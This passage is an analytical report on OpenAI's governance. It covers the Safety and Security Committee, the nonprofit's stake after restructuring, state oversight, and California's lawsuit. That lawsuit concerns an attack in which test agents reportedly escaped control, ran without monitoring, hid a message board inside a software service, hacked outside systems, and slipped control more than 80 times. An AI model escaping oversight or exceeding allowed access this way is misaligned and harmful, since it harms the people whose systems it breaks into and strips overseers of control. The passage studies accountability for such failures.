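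More is known about what happened afterwards. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on July 21, it said the committee would oversee the investigation. It was also regularly briefing the committee on new security controls, which slowed research, and on their effects. A week later it promised to go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI locked away the experimental model and paused some of its training runs, but it is unclear whether the committee ordered these steps, approved them or was only told about them.

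Part-time directors couldn't reasonably be expected to spot a message board hidden inside a software service, but they could have asked more general questions, such as which tests ran without monitoring, who had the authority to stop them, and how soon the committee would hear if a model escaped. In March OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring AI systems used inside the company, so the committee could have required managers to justify any exceptions. It may have asked about them and received a mistaken answer, so the attack doesn't prove that the committee neglected its work. California's attorney general has been investigating the attack, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

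OpenAI's written policies also give models less attention before release than the attack suggests they need. The Preparedness Framework covers models used inside the company. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain objects that this second policy, which carries legal penalties in California, applies largely to models used outside the company. OpenAI intends to keep both policies, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

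Since the attack, OpenAI has added an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. This lets the committee act earlier, if managers send it the results. A rule requiring the committee's approval before any test resumes after an escape would have been more useful in July.

### Who works for the committee?

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the time or help to do its job. The committee's members are part-time directors. D'Angelo runs a company, and Christiano also advises the US government. The group found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to oversee OpenAI Group. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The staff it has announced work mainly on grants and general operations, and in September the Foundation still had no chief executive.

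OpenAI emphasizes the committee's authority. The OpenAI Foundation describes it as governing safety practices "across all of OpenAI", and the company has promised the committee regular contact with its safety and security teams. Both sides may be right, since a committee can have the authority to stop a release but lack the staff to find out whether it should. *OpenAI Report Card* goes too far when it says the committee "technically exists on paper", given the delays that Kolter described under oath.

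The committee's dependence on company staff is probably a bigger weakness than its members' other jobs. The head of safety systems announced his departure shortly before the Hugging Face attack. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI also dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years, most recently the Preparedness team. OpenAI may have moved some of their work elsewhere, but each change could have removed people who knew what to tell the committee.

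Part-time directors routinely oversee complicated businesses. The audit committee of a listed company, for example, usually relies on an outside accounting firm that reports to it directly. No outside firm is known to report to the Safety and Security Committee in this way. After the attack, OpenAI brought in the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to examine how its agents had behaved. The committee could hire its own similar experts to test models before release and to inspect internal experiments without warning.

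Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so a lasting shortage would be largely the fault of the Foundation's directors.

Taylor's testimony suggests why they might not have asked for more. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor answered that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was right that the Foundation doesn't need its own research laboratory, but it does need people who can check what the company's researchers tell the committee. Hiring a few full-time employees with access to incident reports would be an inexpensive first step.

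## What the charity gave up and received when OpenAI was restructured

In the October 2025 recapitalization, the Foundation gave up a claim on OpenAI's future profits that might have been worth trillions of dollars or nothing. In return, it received a 26% stake in OpenAI Group, on which its ability to make grants depends. It also kept the power to choose the company's directors.

A charity can give up its financial stake in a company without giving up control, or it can sell both. Suppose it holds all the votes in a company worth $100 million and has a right to half the profits. If it gives away its share of the profits and keeps the votes, it can still appoint every director, but it is $50 million poorer. If it sells both, it might collect $65 million, because buyers usually pay extra, known as a control premium, for the power to run a company. The charity would then have no say in the company,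 but it could spend the money on its purpose in other ways.

### What the nonprofit owned under the capped structure

From 2019 the nonprofit had two financial interests in its for-profit arm. One was an ordinary capped stake, which it got in exchange for assets it transferred to the new partnership. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to California's attorney general, says an independent valuation put the stake at the assets' fair market value. Press reports in 2023 put the stake at about 2%.

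The nonprofit's other interest was the right to whatever remained after investors and employees had reached their caps. First-round investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, so one who put in $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, and any further profit went to the nonprofit. Greg Brockman wrote in 2019 that success would create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company", and that all but a fraction would go back to the world.

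With caps that high, this right would pay the nonprofit nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. OpenAI also warned investors that it might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research.

Microsoft negotiated different terms. Its planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the roughly $13 billion invested, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The documents came out at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire reports that, under a footnote in an internal memo, the return would rise by 20% a year from 2025, roughly doubling in four years.

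The $92 billion was apparently Microsoft's cap. If so, 15 annual increases of 20% would have raised it to about $1.4 trillion. A growing cap hurts the nonprofit when profits arrive slowly, because Microsoft can take more of them first. Satya Nadella confirmed the figures in court but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

The nonprofit also had a right that is hard to price. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit to govern. The nonprofit could therefore have decided not to sell AGI at all.

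### The plan to end nonprofit control

In September 2024, news outlets reported that Sam Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI published its plan that December. A public benefit corporation would run the company, and the nonprofit would hold a minority of the shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

In January 2025 the nonprofit's proposed stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that this was 19% of the company at its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, or 9% at the $340 billion valuation at which OpenAI was then raising money. The nonprofit would have lost control under this plan, so a fair price would have included a control premium.

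In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI, more than three times the reported figure. OpenAI's board rejected the offer. The company's lawyers later called the offer a "sham bid by a financially motivated competitor". They had some grounds for this, since Musk owned a rival AI company and his own lawyers had said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI abandoned its for-profit plan.

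The board also had a good reason to refuse Musk's offer even if it was sincere, because a charity with a mission to benefit humanity doesn't have to sell control to the highest bidder. But this doesn't justify giving the same control to other investors for a third of the price. Musk might have had to pay if the board had accepted, so his bid was at least some evidence that $30 billion was too low.

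In its April 2025 answer to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) denied that the nonprofit would "convert" into a for-profit, saying it would continue to exist and be among the best-resourced nonprofits in history. OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control at that point, so it was defending how much money the charity would have.

Former employees joined legal advocates that month in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations separately petitioned California to block the restructuring, have the charity's assets properly valued, and give those assets to charities independent of OpenAI.

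California had done something similar in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. Those deals put the insurers' charitable wealth into new institutions such as the California Endowment, which the companies didn't govern, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that the health care cases relied on a statute that applies only to health facilities. They also said it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. That was correct on May 15, when they wrote, but OpenAI had changed its plan only ten days earlier, after the petition.

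In their letter, the lawyers supported the revised plan by quoting a court brief that former employees had filed on Musk's side. The brief called the nonprofit's control over the for-profit arm "a crucial part" of OpenAI's strategy, and the lawyers presented this as praise for the structure that OpenAI now intended to keep.

### The reversal of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, so opponents of the original restructuring plan had won back much of what it would have given up. In the same announcement, Altman said OpenAI would remove its profit caps, which would end the nonprofit's claim to the largest profits. He wrote that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

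Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* questions Altman's explanation. It argues that the profit caps would matter only if OpenAI did extraordinarily well, so investors had little reason to fight them unless they thought this was a real possibility. That is a good argument, but investors may also have disliked a structure that made their claims hard to value or sell.

OpenAI told California that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it soon. According to Obsolete, $26.6 billion was at stake. These conditions made a deal more urgent, but OpenAI had agreed to them.

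The reversal left the nonprofit's share unsettled. Zeff (2025) reported in *Delaware attorney general reportedly hires a bank to evaluate OpenAI's restructuring plan* that OpenAI and Microsoft had each hired investment banks. Delaware's attorney general hired Moelis & Company for a separate estimate of what the nonprofit should receive. During the negotiations, the advocacy group Public Citizen urged California and Delaware to reject a plan that would have given the nonprofit $100 billion in stock (*Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*).

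Microsoft could block the restructuring, and OpenAI needed nearly a year to agree on terms with it. Fortune (2025) described those talks as the main obstacle to the deal.

### The October 2025 terms

| Party | What it gave up | What it kept or received |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit | All profits above the caps, day-to-day authority over the business, and the right to govern AGI | 26% of the equity (about $130 billion), a warrant for more, and the power to appoint directors |
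| Microsoft | Its exclusive cloud rights and any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware | 27% of the equity (about $135 billion) without a cap, and access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including AGI |
| Employees and other investors | Their capped claims | 47% of the equity, without caps |

OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft lifted a restriction on OpenAI's ability to raise capital, Fortune reported. Microsoft's claim on the business is larger than its 27% stake because it reportedly also kept a roughly 20% share of OpenAI's revenue until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has built AGI. OpenAI owes this money whether or not it makes a profit, so the payments reduce what is left for stockholders, including the Foundation. A later amendment reportedly capped these payments at $38 billion.

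The Foundation holds a warrant that lets it buy more shares at a set price. The Foundation gets extra stock only if OpenAI Group's shares trade at more than ten times their October 2025 price when the warrant expires after 15 years. At 20 times that price, it would get a lot.

OpenAI says the size of the award depends on the share price when the warrant expires. This weakens the concern in Not For Private Gain that the warrant rewards speed, because a rushed launch in 2027 would increase the award only if it left the share price higher in 2040.

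OpenAI hasn't said how many shares the warrant covers. PitchBook (2026) lists this as a problem for investors too, because they can't calculate how much the award would dilute their holdings. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a value of $5 trillion. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description, because $5 trillion is only ten times the October 2025 valuation, and a right to buy shares at ten times the old price should be worth little at that point. Perhaps the warrant awards a large block of shares as soon as the share price passes that level.

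The Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring gives the best available estimate of the warrant's value. The Foundation reported $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The rights, which are apparently the warrant, were valued at nearly a fifth as much as the equity, so whoever made the estimate considered a tenfold rise a real possibility.

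### Comparing the old claim with a 26% stake

A simple model can show when the nonprofit was better off with its claim to everything above the caps, and when it is better off with 26%. OpenAI never disclosed the caps in full, so the model needs some invented figures:

- The caps of all investors and employees add up to $1 trillion and don't grow.
- OpenAI never takes on new investors.
- Over its lifetime, OpenAI pays out either $300 billion in total (the modest outcome) or $10 trillion (the very large one), both in today's money.
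- The nonprofit's old 2% stake and its new warrant don't count.

In the modest outcome, the old claim pays nothing, because investors and employees take the whole $300 billion before reaching their caps. A 26% stake pays $78 billion. In the very large outcome, the old claim pays $9 trillion, which is everything above the first trillion, and the 26% stake pays $2.6 trillion.

Nobody knew in 2025 which outcome would happen, so each claim's value depends on the probabilities. If the very large outcome has a 2% chance, the old claim is worth, on average, 2% of $9 trillion, or $180 billion.

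| Chance of the very large outcome | Average total payout | Value of the old claim | Value of 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $397 billion | $90 billion | $103 billion |
| 2% | $494 billion | $180 billion | $128 billion |
| 5% | $785 billion | $450 billion | $204 billion |
| 10% | $1.27 trillion | $900 billion | $330 billion |

The two claims are worth the same when the chance of the very large outcome is about 1.2%. Above that, the old claim is worth more, and the gap grows quickly. All of the old claim's value comes from the very large outcome, so doubling the chance doubles its value. The 26% stake also pays in the modest outcome, so its value changes much less.

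Whether the nonprofit seems to have done well therefore depends on how likely one thinks OpenAI is to transform the world economy. If the chance is 1%, the 26% stake is worth more than what the nonprofit gave up, but if it is 10%, the nonprofit gave up $900 billion for about a third of that.

The company's valuation is a rough check on these probabilities. In October 2025 investors valued OpenAI Group at about $500 billion, which is close to the average payout in the 2% row. On that row's estimate, the nonprofit exchanged something worth $180 billion for stock worth $128 billion. Adding the warrant at its year-end value of $26.8 billion reduces the shortfall to about $25 billion.

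That shortfall depends on the invented caps. If they had totaled $3 trillion, the old claim would have been worth $140 billion at the same 2% chance, and the nonprofit would have gained slightly from the restructuring. Microsoft's rising cap suggests that the true total might have become large over time. But Obsolete uses an economist's estimates of the value of AGI to describe a scenario where OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. In this model, the old claim would then pay almost $30 trillion, while the 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion.

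### The case that the price was fair

The nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Altman reportedly took no equity. Delaware's attorney general, whose stated aims included fair financial treatment of the nonprofit, had Moelis's analysis and chose not to object. The nonprofit's final stake was worth more than four times the $30 billion reported in January. Much of that increase came from OpenAI's rising valuation, but the nonprofit's percentage also rose, even though it would now keep its power to appoint directors.

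A charity also has reasons to prefer a smaller but more dependable amount. Under the old terms, the Foundation might have waited decades for profits above the caps, and they might never have come. It can sell ordinary stock and use the money for medical research much sooner.

The best argument for the price is that the old claim might have lost much of its value if the nonprofit had kept it. OpenAI's chance of a very large success depends on raising money, and investors wanted the caps removed. If that chance were 1% under the old structure and 2% under the new one, the nonprofit would have gained by exchanging a claim worth $90 billion for a stake worth $128 billion.

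Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise money. His argument is convincing for an investor with a cap that high, since someone who invests at a $500 billion valuation could hardly expect a hundredfold return. It is less convincing for Microsoft, whose target was about seven times its investment.

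### The case that the nonprofit received too little

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that before the restructuring, the nonprofit held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. He thinks a fair exchange would have left it with more than half the shares, and that its control alone should have entitled it to 20% to 40%.

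The second argument overstates what the nonprofit gave up in the final deal, because the nonprofit still appoints every director. But it did give up direct management of the business and its right to govern AGI, and OpenAI has never said what the nonprofit received for either.

A stronger criticism is that, given its purpose, the nonprofit might have been wrong to sell its claim to profits above the caps, even at a fair market price. OpenAI introduced the caps in case AI made a small group of people fantastically rich. Altman once said that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". An ordinary investor might reasonably trade an unlikely fortune for a steadier return, but a charity that exists to make sure AGI benefits all of humanity should care more than other owners about who gets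 that fortune.

In the model's very large outcome, the Foundation would still have $2.6 trillion plus the warrant, probably more than any charity could spend well. But private shareholders would get the other $6.4 trillion that the old terms would have given the Foundation.

OpenAI Group's valuation has since risen to $1.25 trillion. If the whole increase came from a better chance of the very large outcome, that chance would now be about 10%, and the exchange would look terrible in hindsight. But some of the increase surely has other causes, including growth in the ordinary business and investors' cash. Some of it may also have required the restructuring.

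The nonprofit probably got close to a fair market price in October 2025, or somewhat less. Outsiders can't be more precise because OpenAI has not published the caps, the size of the warrant or its advisers' analysis. Anyone who believed what OpenAI had said about the likely value of AGI would have wanted the nonprofit to hold out for much more.

### The Foundation's assets and grants

The nonprofit was small before the recapitalization. Its 2024 tax return lists one employee and $4,433 in contributions received, and it made $7.5 million in grants that year. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

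In 2025 the charity awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations. Most of this was a round of grants announced in December for work such as job training, civic engagement and teaching people about AI. One grantee, the community organizing network PICO California, belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. PICO's director said its $450,000 grant came with no unusual restrictions on advocacy.

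Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the OpenAI Foundation's December grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money". They came to about one four-thousandth of the OpenAI Foundation's year-end assets. That comparison is a little harsh, because the OpenAI Foundation had held its stock for only two months and would have had to sell some to have money to spend.

The Foundation has been giving more in 2026. It approved $1 billion in grants over about eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing. At that rate of approval, the Foundation would take nearly 17 years to fulfil its $25 billion commitment to health research and AI resilience. OpenAI has given no timetable for that commitment.

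No law requires the Foundation to give money away faster. Most large private foundations must distribute about 5% of their assets each year, but the Foundation is legally a public charity despite its name, so the rule doesn't apply to it. Five percent of its assets would be more than $8 billion. To give that much, it would have to sell about 6% of its OpenAI stock every year at the 2025 price.

The EyesOnOpenAI coalition wants the OpenAI Foundation to diversify its holdings, because a fall in AI valuations could wipe out much of its wealth. The Foundation would keep its Class N control of the board if it sold shares to do this. Selling would also reduce a conflict of interest in its grantmaking. Not For Private Gain warns that the Foundation might avoid funding safety research that could expose risks in OpenAI's own models, and might favor job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT.

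## How state attorneys general supervise the board

No shareholder, member or voter can remove the OpenAI Foundation's directors. The outsiders with the most authority over them are the attorneys general of Delaware and California, elected officials who supervise charities on the public's behalf. Both chose not to oppose the recapitalization in October 2025, in return for promises about how the Foundation would govern OpenAI Group. A year later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. He relied on laws that apply to any business, so the case may never test those promises.

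### Why a charity needs a public enforcer

Shareholders lose money when a company's directors misbehave, so they have a reason to watch the board and sometimes to sue it. A charity's beneficiaries rarely have as much at stake individually, and most have no right to sue. If everyone the Foundation exists to benefit could sue, its directors might spend years and a lot of charitable money defending cases brought by people who disagree about what would benefit humanity. The law mostly avoids this by leaving such suits to the state attorney general, who decides which complaints justify a lawsuit.

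An attorney general can also decline to act. California declined to join Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable status, and in June 2025 it refused to reconsider. A deputy attorney general wrote that no statute provided for reconsideration and that the office was replying "as a courtesy", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025). Attorney General Rob Bonta had good reason to stay out of a competitor's lawsuit while he was running his own investigation. But someone who thinks an attorney general is too lenient usually has little recourse until the next election.

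### The powers of each state

Delaware's attorney general has the more direct authority, because the OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation and its directors' duties come from Delaware law. The California attorney general's authority depends on OpenAI's operations in the state. California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act makes the attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets, and it covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California.

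In 2025, nonprofits and labor leaders asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to block OpenAI's restructuring. Their *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* relied on his power to investigate transactions and to enforce a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use assets for the purpose for which they were given. In its reply to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) denied breaching any such trust. It also noted disputes over how far his authority reached and whether California or Delaware law applied.

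Both attorneys general began by investigating. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank. Rob Bonta of California said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his investigation had lasted a year and a half. An attorney general can also demand documents, as Bonta did with a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack at the end of September 2026.

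An attorney general who objects to a transaction is in practice threatening to ask a court to stop it. This threat was powerful in 2025 because investors had made billions of dollars conditional on a quick restructuring. OpenAI could have lost that money during a long lawsuit even if it eventually won. The states have had less leverage since the restructuring closed. If OpenAI refuses a request now, they generally have to sue and prove their case.

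Removing a director would be even harder, because the memorandum doesn't give Bonta the power to do it himself and he would have to persuade a judge. Courts normally decide disputes about a corporation's internal affairs, including who sits on its board, under the law of the state where it was formed, so a California judge would probably apply Delaware law. The judge would presumably want proof of serious misconduct, not just a disagreement about whether a model was safe.

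### The terms of the California memorandum

The California memorandum is an agreement between the attorney general and the nonprofit. OpenAI Group isn't a party in its own name, although many of the promises concern its conduct. If OpenAI Group broke one of them, California might have to sue the nonprofit for failing to make its subsidiary comply. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company signed for the nonprofit, which had almost no staff of its own.

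Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the company's mission
- a change to its certificate that removes or materially weakens the Class N rights
- a move of either organization's headquarters out of California

Three weeks is very little time to assess a transaction of this size. But under paragraph 20, a notice doesn't count until it includes all the material facts, so the attorney general can gain time by showing that something is missing. He can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only for transactions that require notice. If Bonta wanted an engineer to check what managers tell the Safety and Security Committee, California would have to pay.

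The notice doesn't give an attorney general a veto, so one who disliked a proposed merger would have to persuade the Foundation to refuse it or go to court. Paragraph 19 also leaves out some important decisions, such as appointing more dual directors or selling the Foundation's ordinary stock. The Foundation must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't specify how many days.

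The rest of the time, the state depends on meetings. Paragraph 18 of the memorandum requires senior people from OpenAI Group to be available to meet every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". The memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish what is discussed at the meetings.

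Bonta's decision not to object depended on information from OpenAI, including its assurance that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit. Paragraph 22 makes his decision conditional on OpenAI not having left out important facts, and in paragraph 28 he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". If he discovered that OpenAI had misled him, he could argue that he was free to object after all. Reversing the recapitalization would be very hard, though, because investors have since put in more than $100 billion. More realistically, he would use the threat of objecting to obtain new conditions.

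Disputes under the memorandum go to San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI accepted that court's jurisdiction, so it cannot argue that they belong in Delaware's courts. But paragraph 5 defines the Foundation directors' duties by Delaware law, so a San Francisco judge would have to apply Delaware law to those duties.

Neither side can end the memorandum alone, but a future attorney general could agree with OpenAI to terminate it. The memorandum doesn't require them to consult the public first. An attorney general could also leave it in force and never use it.

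California has an interest in OpenAI's success. Six of the memorandum's nine introductory clauses are about OpenAI's ties to the state, such as the thousands of jobs it provides there and the tax revenue it will bring. Bonta listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won, alongside protection of the charity's assets and priority for safety. An official who wants a company to stay has some reason not to press it too hard, but this didn't stop Bonta from suing OpenAI about a year later.

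In Delaware, Jennings instead issued a Statement of No Objection after securing a list of commitments. As the Delaware Department of Justice summarizes them, they match California's on the most important points of control: the power to appoint directors, the mission-only rule, the committee's power to halt a release, and two directors who serve only the Foundation. Delaware also gets advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". That phrase could cover changes that aren't on California's list, such as a large change in the board's membership, but OpenAI would have more room to argue about what is significant. The summary doesn't mention regular meetings, paid experts or a particular court.

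### Which promises could a court enforce?

A judge can enforce a promise to do a specific thing by a certain date much more easily than a promise to do something well.

| Promise in the California memorandum | What a court could check | What would be hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days' notice of listed changes | When the attorney general received a complete notice | Little, apart from whether a fact was material |
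| A second director who serves only the Foundation | The members of both boards | Little |
| A public report on the mission at least once a year | Whether OpenAI Group published one | Whether it demonstrates any progress |
| Headquarters in California | Where the offices are | Whether the mission or directors' duties justified a move |
| Free staff and resources for the Foundation | What the Foundation requested and received | That the Foundation should have asked for more |
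| Only the mission counts on safety issues | Whether the company's certificate contains the rule | What directors had in mind when they voted |
| "Robust" policies on conflicts of interest | Whether the policies exist | That they are too weak |
| Measures to reduce risks "to teens and others" | Whether OpenAI takes any measures | That it should have done more |

The promise about teenagers is probably the weakest, because it commits OpenAI only to "continue to undertake measures", which almost any safety feature would satisfy. Yet by November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over alleged harm from its chatbot, including harm to children, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

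The memorandum doesn't set fines or other penalties. If OpenAI failed to give a notice or publish a report, a judge would most likely order it to comply. Such an order could matter a lot if OpenAI had hidden a merger from the state and a judge could still stop it, but an order to publish a late report wouldn't worry the company much.

### The first year

When the states announced their agreements, Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings spoke of a continuing duty to hold it accountable, "including and especially safety".

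OpenAI met the most specific deadline when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* nevertheless grades board governance as "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". The grade is harsh but mostly defensible, because so many directors still sit on both boards. But if Bonta intended the charity's board to be independent of the company's, he should have negotiated for a majority of separate directors.

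Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the company to properly staff and resource the Safety and Security Committee, but only as the Foundation reasonably requests. *OpenAI Report Card* mistakenly places this obligation on the Foundation. If the Foundation's directors request too little, California would have to argue that they breached their duties to the charity, which is harder to prove than a breach of the memorandum.

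Experts identified many of these weaknesses at the start. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the value of the new structure would depend on who sat on the committee and how active they were. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted the committee to be more independent. Zico Kolter's testimony about two formal delays is partly reassuring on Bartlett's point. Adler's concern remains, because most of the committee's members are also directors of the company.

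In May 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to revisit the agreement, arguing that the trial of Musk's lawsuit was producing new evidence of governance failures and that the deal hadn't adequately protected the mission or the charity's money (EyesOnOpenAI, 2026). The reliance clauses give Bonta a legal basis for revisiting the agreement if the trial revealed something important that OpenAI had kept from him. They would be much less useful if the evidence only confirmed that he had made a weak bargain, since he knew about the overlapping boards when he agreed.

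### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served the subpoena later that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. Paragraph 23 of the memorandum preserves both sides' rights in any other litigation, so the memorandum didn't prevent the suit.

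The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it deliberately removed safeguards during tests and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The second is public nuisance law. Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which is a condition that harms or endangers many people, such as a factory polluting a town's water.

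If the nuisance claim relied on a single attack, OpenAI could answer that the danger is over. So Bonta points to other incidents, including attacks on foreign government databases of health information and on OpenAI's own systems. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number alone doesn't show how serious the incidents were, since it might include both an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into a hospital.

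Under charity law, Bonta would probably have had to show that the Foundation's directors breached their duties. That would have been difficult, especially because the directors may not have known about the warning signs before the attack. It is also unclear whether the charity lost anything as a result of the attack. The case he chose lets him focus on what OpenAI did and told the public, regardless of what its directors knew. It also lets him sue the company that ran the tests and avoid most of the argument over whether California can apply its own law to the board of a Delaware charity.

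The possible remedies also suit the problem better than those of charity law, which is better suited to recovering misused assets or replacing directors. A judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, and Bonta wants the company to give up profits from the risky practices, as Boone reports. At his press conference, Bonta compared AI models to cars and toys, which no one may build or test without proper safeguards if they can hurt people (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). On that view, it hardly matters that a charity controls the company. This choice of law also spares Bonta from arguing that the governance agreement he had welcomed a year earlier had failed, though that may have had nothing to do with his decision.

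Bonta blames the attack on "an internal culture" at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. But when he introduces the case, he uses "OpenAI" to mean both the Foundation and the company, so he doesn't distinguish the failings of the charity's directors from those of the company's managers.

The Foundation might defend itself by arguing that it only appoints directors and makes grants, and that OpenAI Group ran the tests. Bret Taylor made a similar distinction at the Musk trial. But the Foundation told both states that its own committee oversees safety in model development, and denying responsibility for the tests would weaken its claim to control the company on safety. If it accepts responsibility, it may have to pay penalties from charitable assets that the attorney general is also supposed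 to protect.

Neither claim requires the court to decide whether the directors were loyal to the mission, whether the committee did its job or whether the mission-only rule works. The judge could rule for California without interpreting the memorandum. Documents from the case might still show what managers told the committee in June and July, and Bonta could use them in a later case against the directors.

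The state's complaints about secrecy also raise doubts about the memorandum's system of meetings. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. A company that expects a lawsuit has reason to be careful about what it hands over, and California sued less than seven weeks after the September subpoena. OpenAI itself also supplied the figure of 80 incidents. Still, the memorandum was supposed to give the state timely information about OpenAI's operations, and Bonta says he couldn't get it even with subpoenas.

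OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions or goals. He also said it had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. There is some support for the claim that other labs share the problem. Johnson notes that METR, which tests AI models, told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a shared problem doesn't excuse OpenAI if it knew that its test environment was unsafe. The claim may have more influence on what a judge orders OpenAI to do, since a court would be reluctant to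 demand controls that no lab has built.

Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on November 22, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Other states have treated OpenAI as an ordinary business too. The Florida Attorney General also relied on consumer protection and public nuisance law in a case filed in June over ChatGPT, and sought to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

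The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating on similar grounds whether leading AI companies are illegally putting consumers at risk. On October 14 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. It is asking both companies the same questions, although only OpenAI is controlled by a charity.

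## Private lawsuits and the record a court examines

An attorney general might never ask a court whether a charity's directors served its mission, and California didn't when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A few private people can ask that question themselves because they have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Elon Musk got furthest, taking OpenAI to trial in spring 2026 as a former donor. He lost because he had sued too late, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. By then his lawyers had obtained emails, a founder's private journal and hours of sworn testimony, the kind of evidence a judge would use to assess OpenAI's directors.

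### Directors and stockholders who can sue

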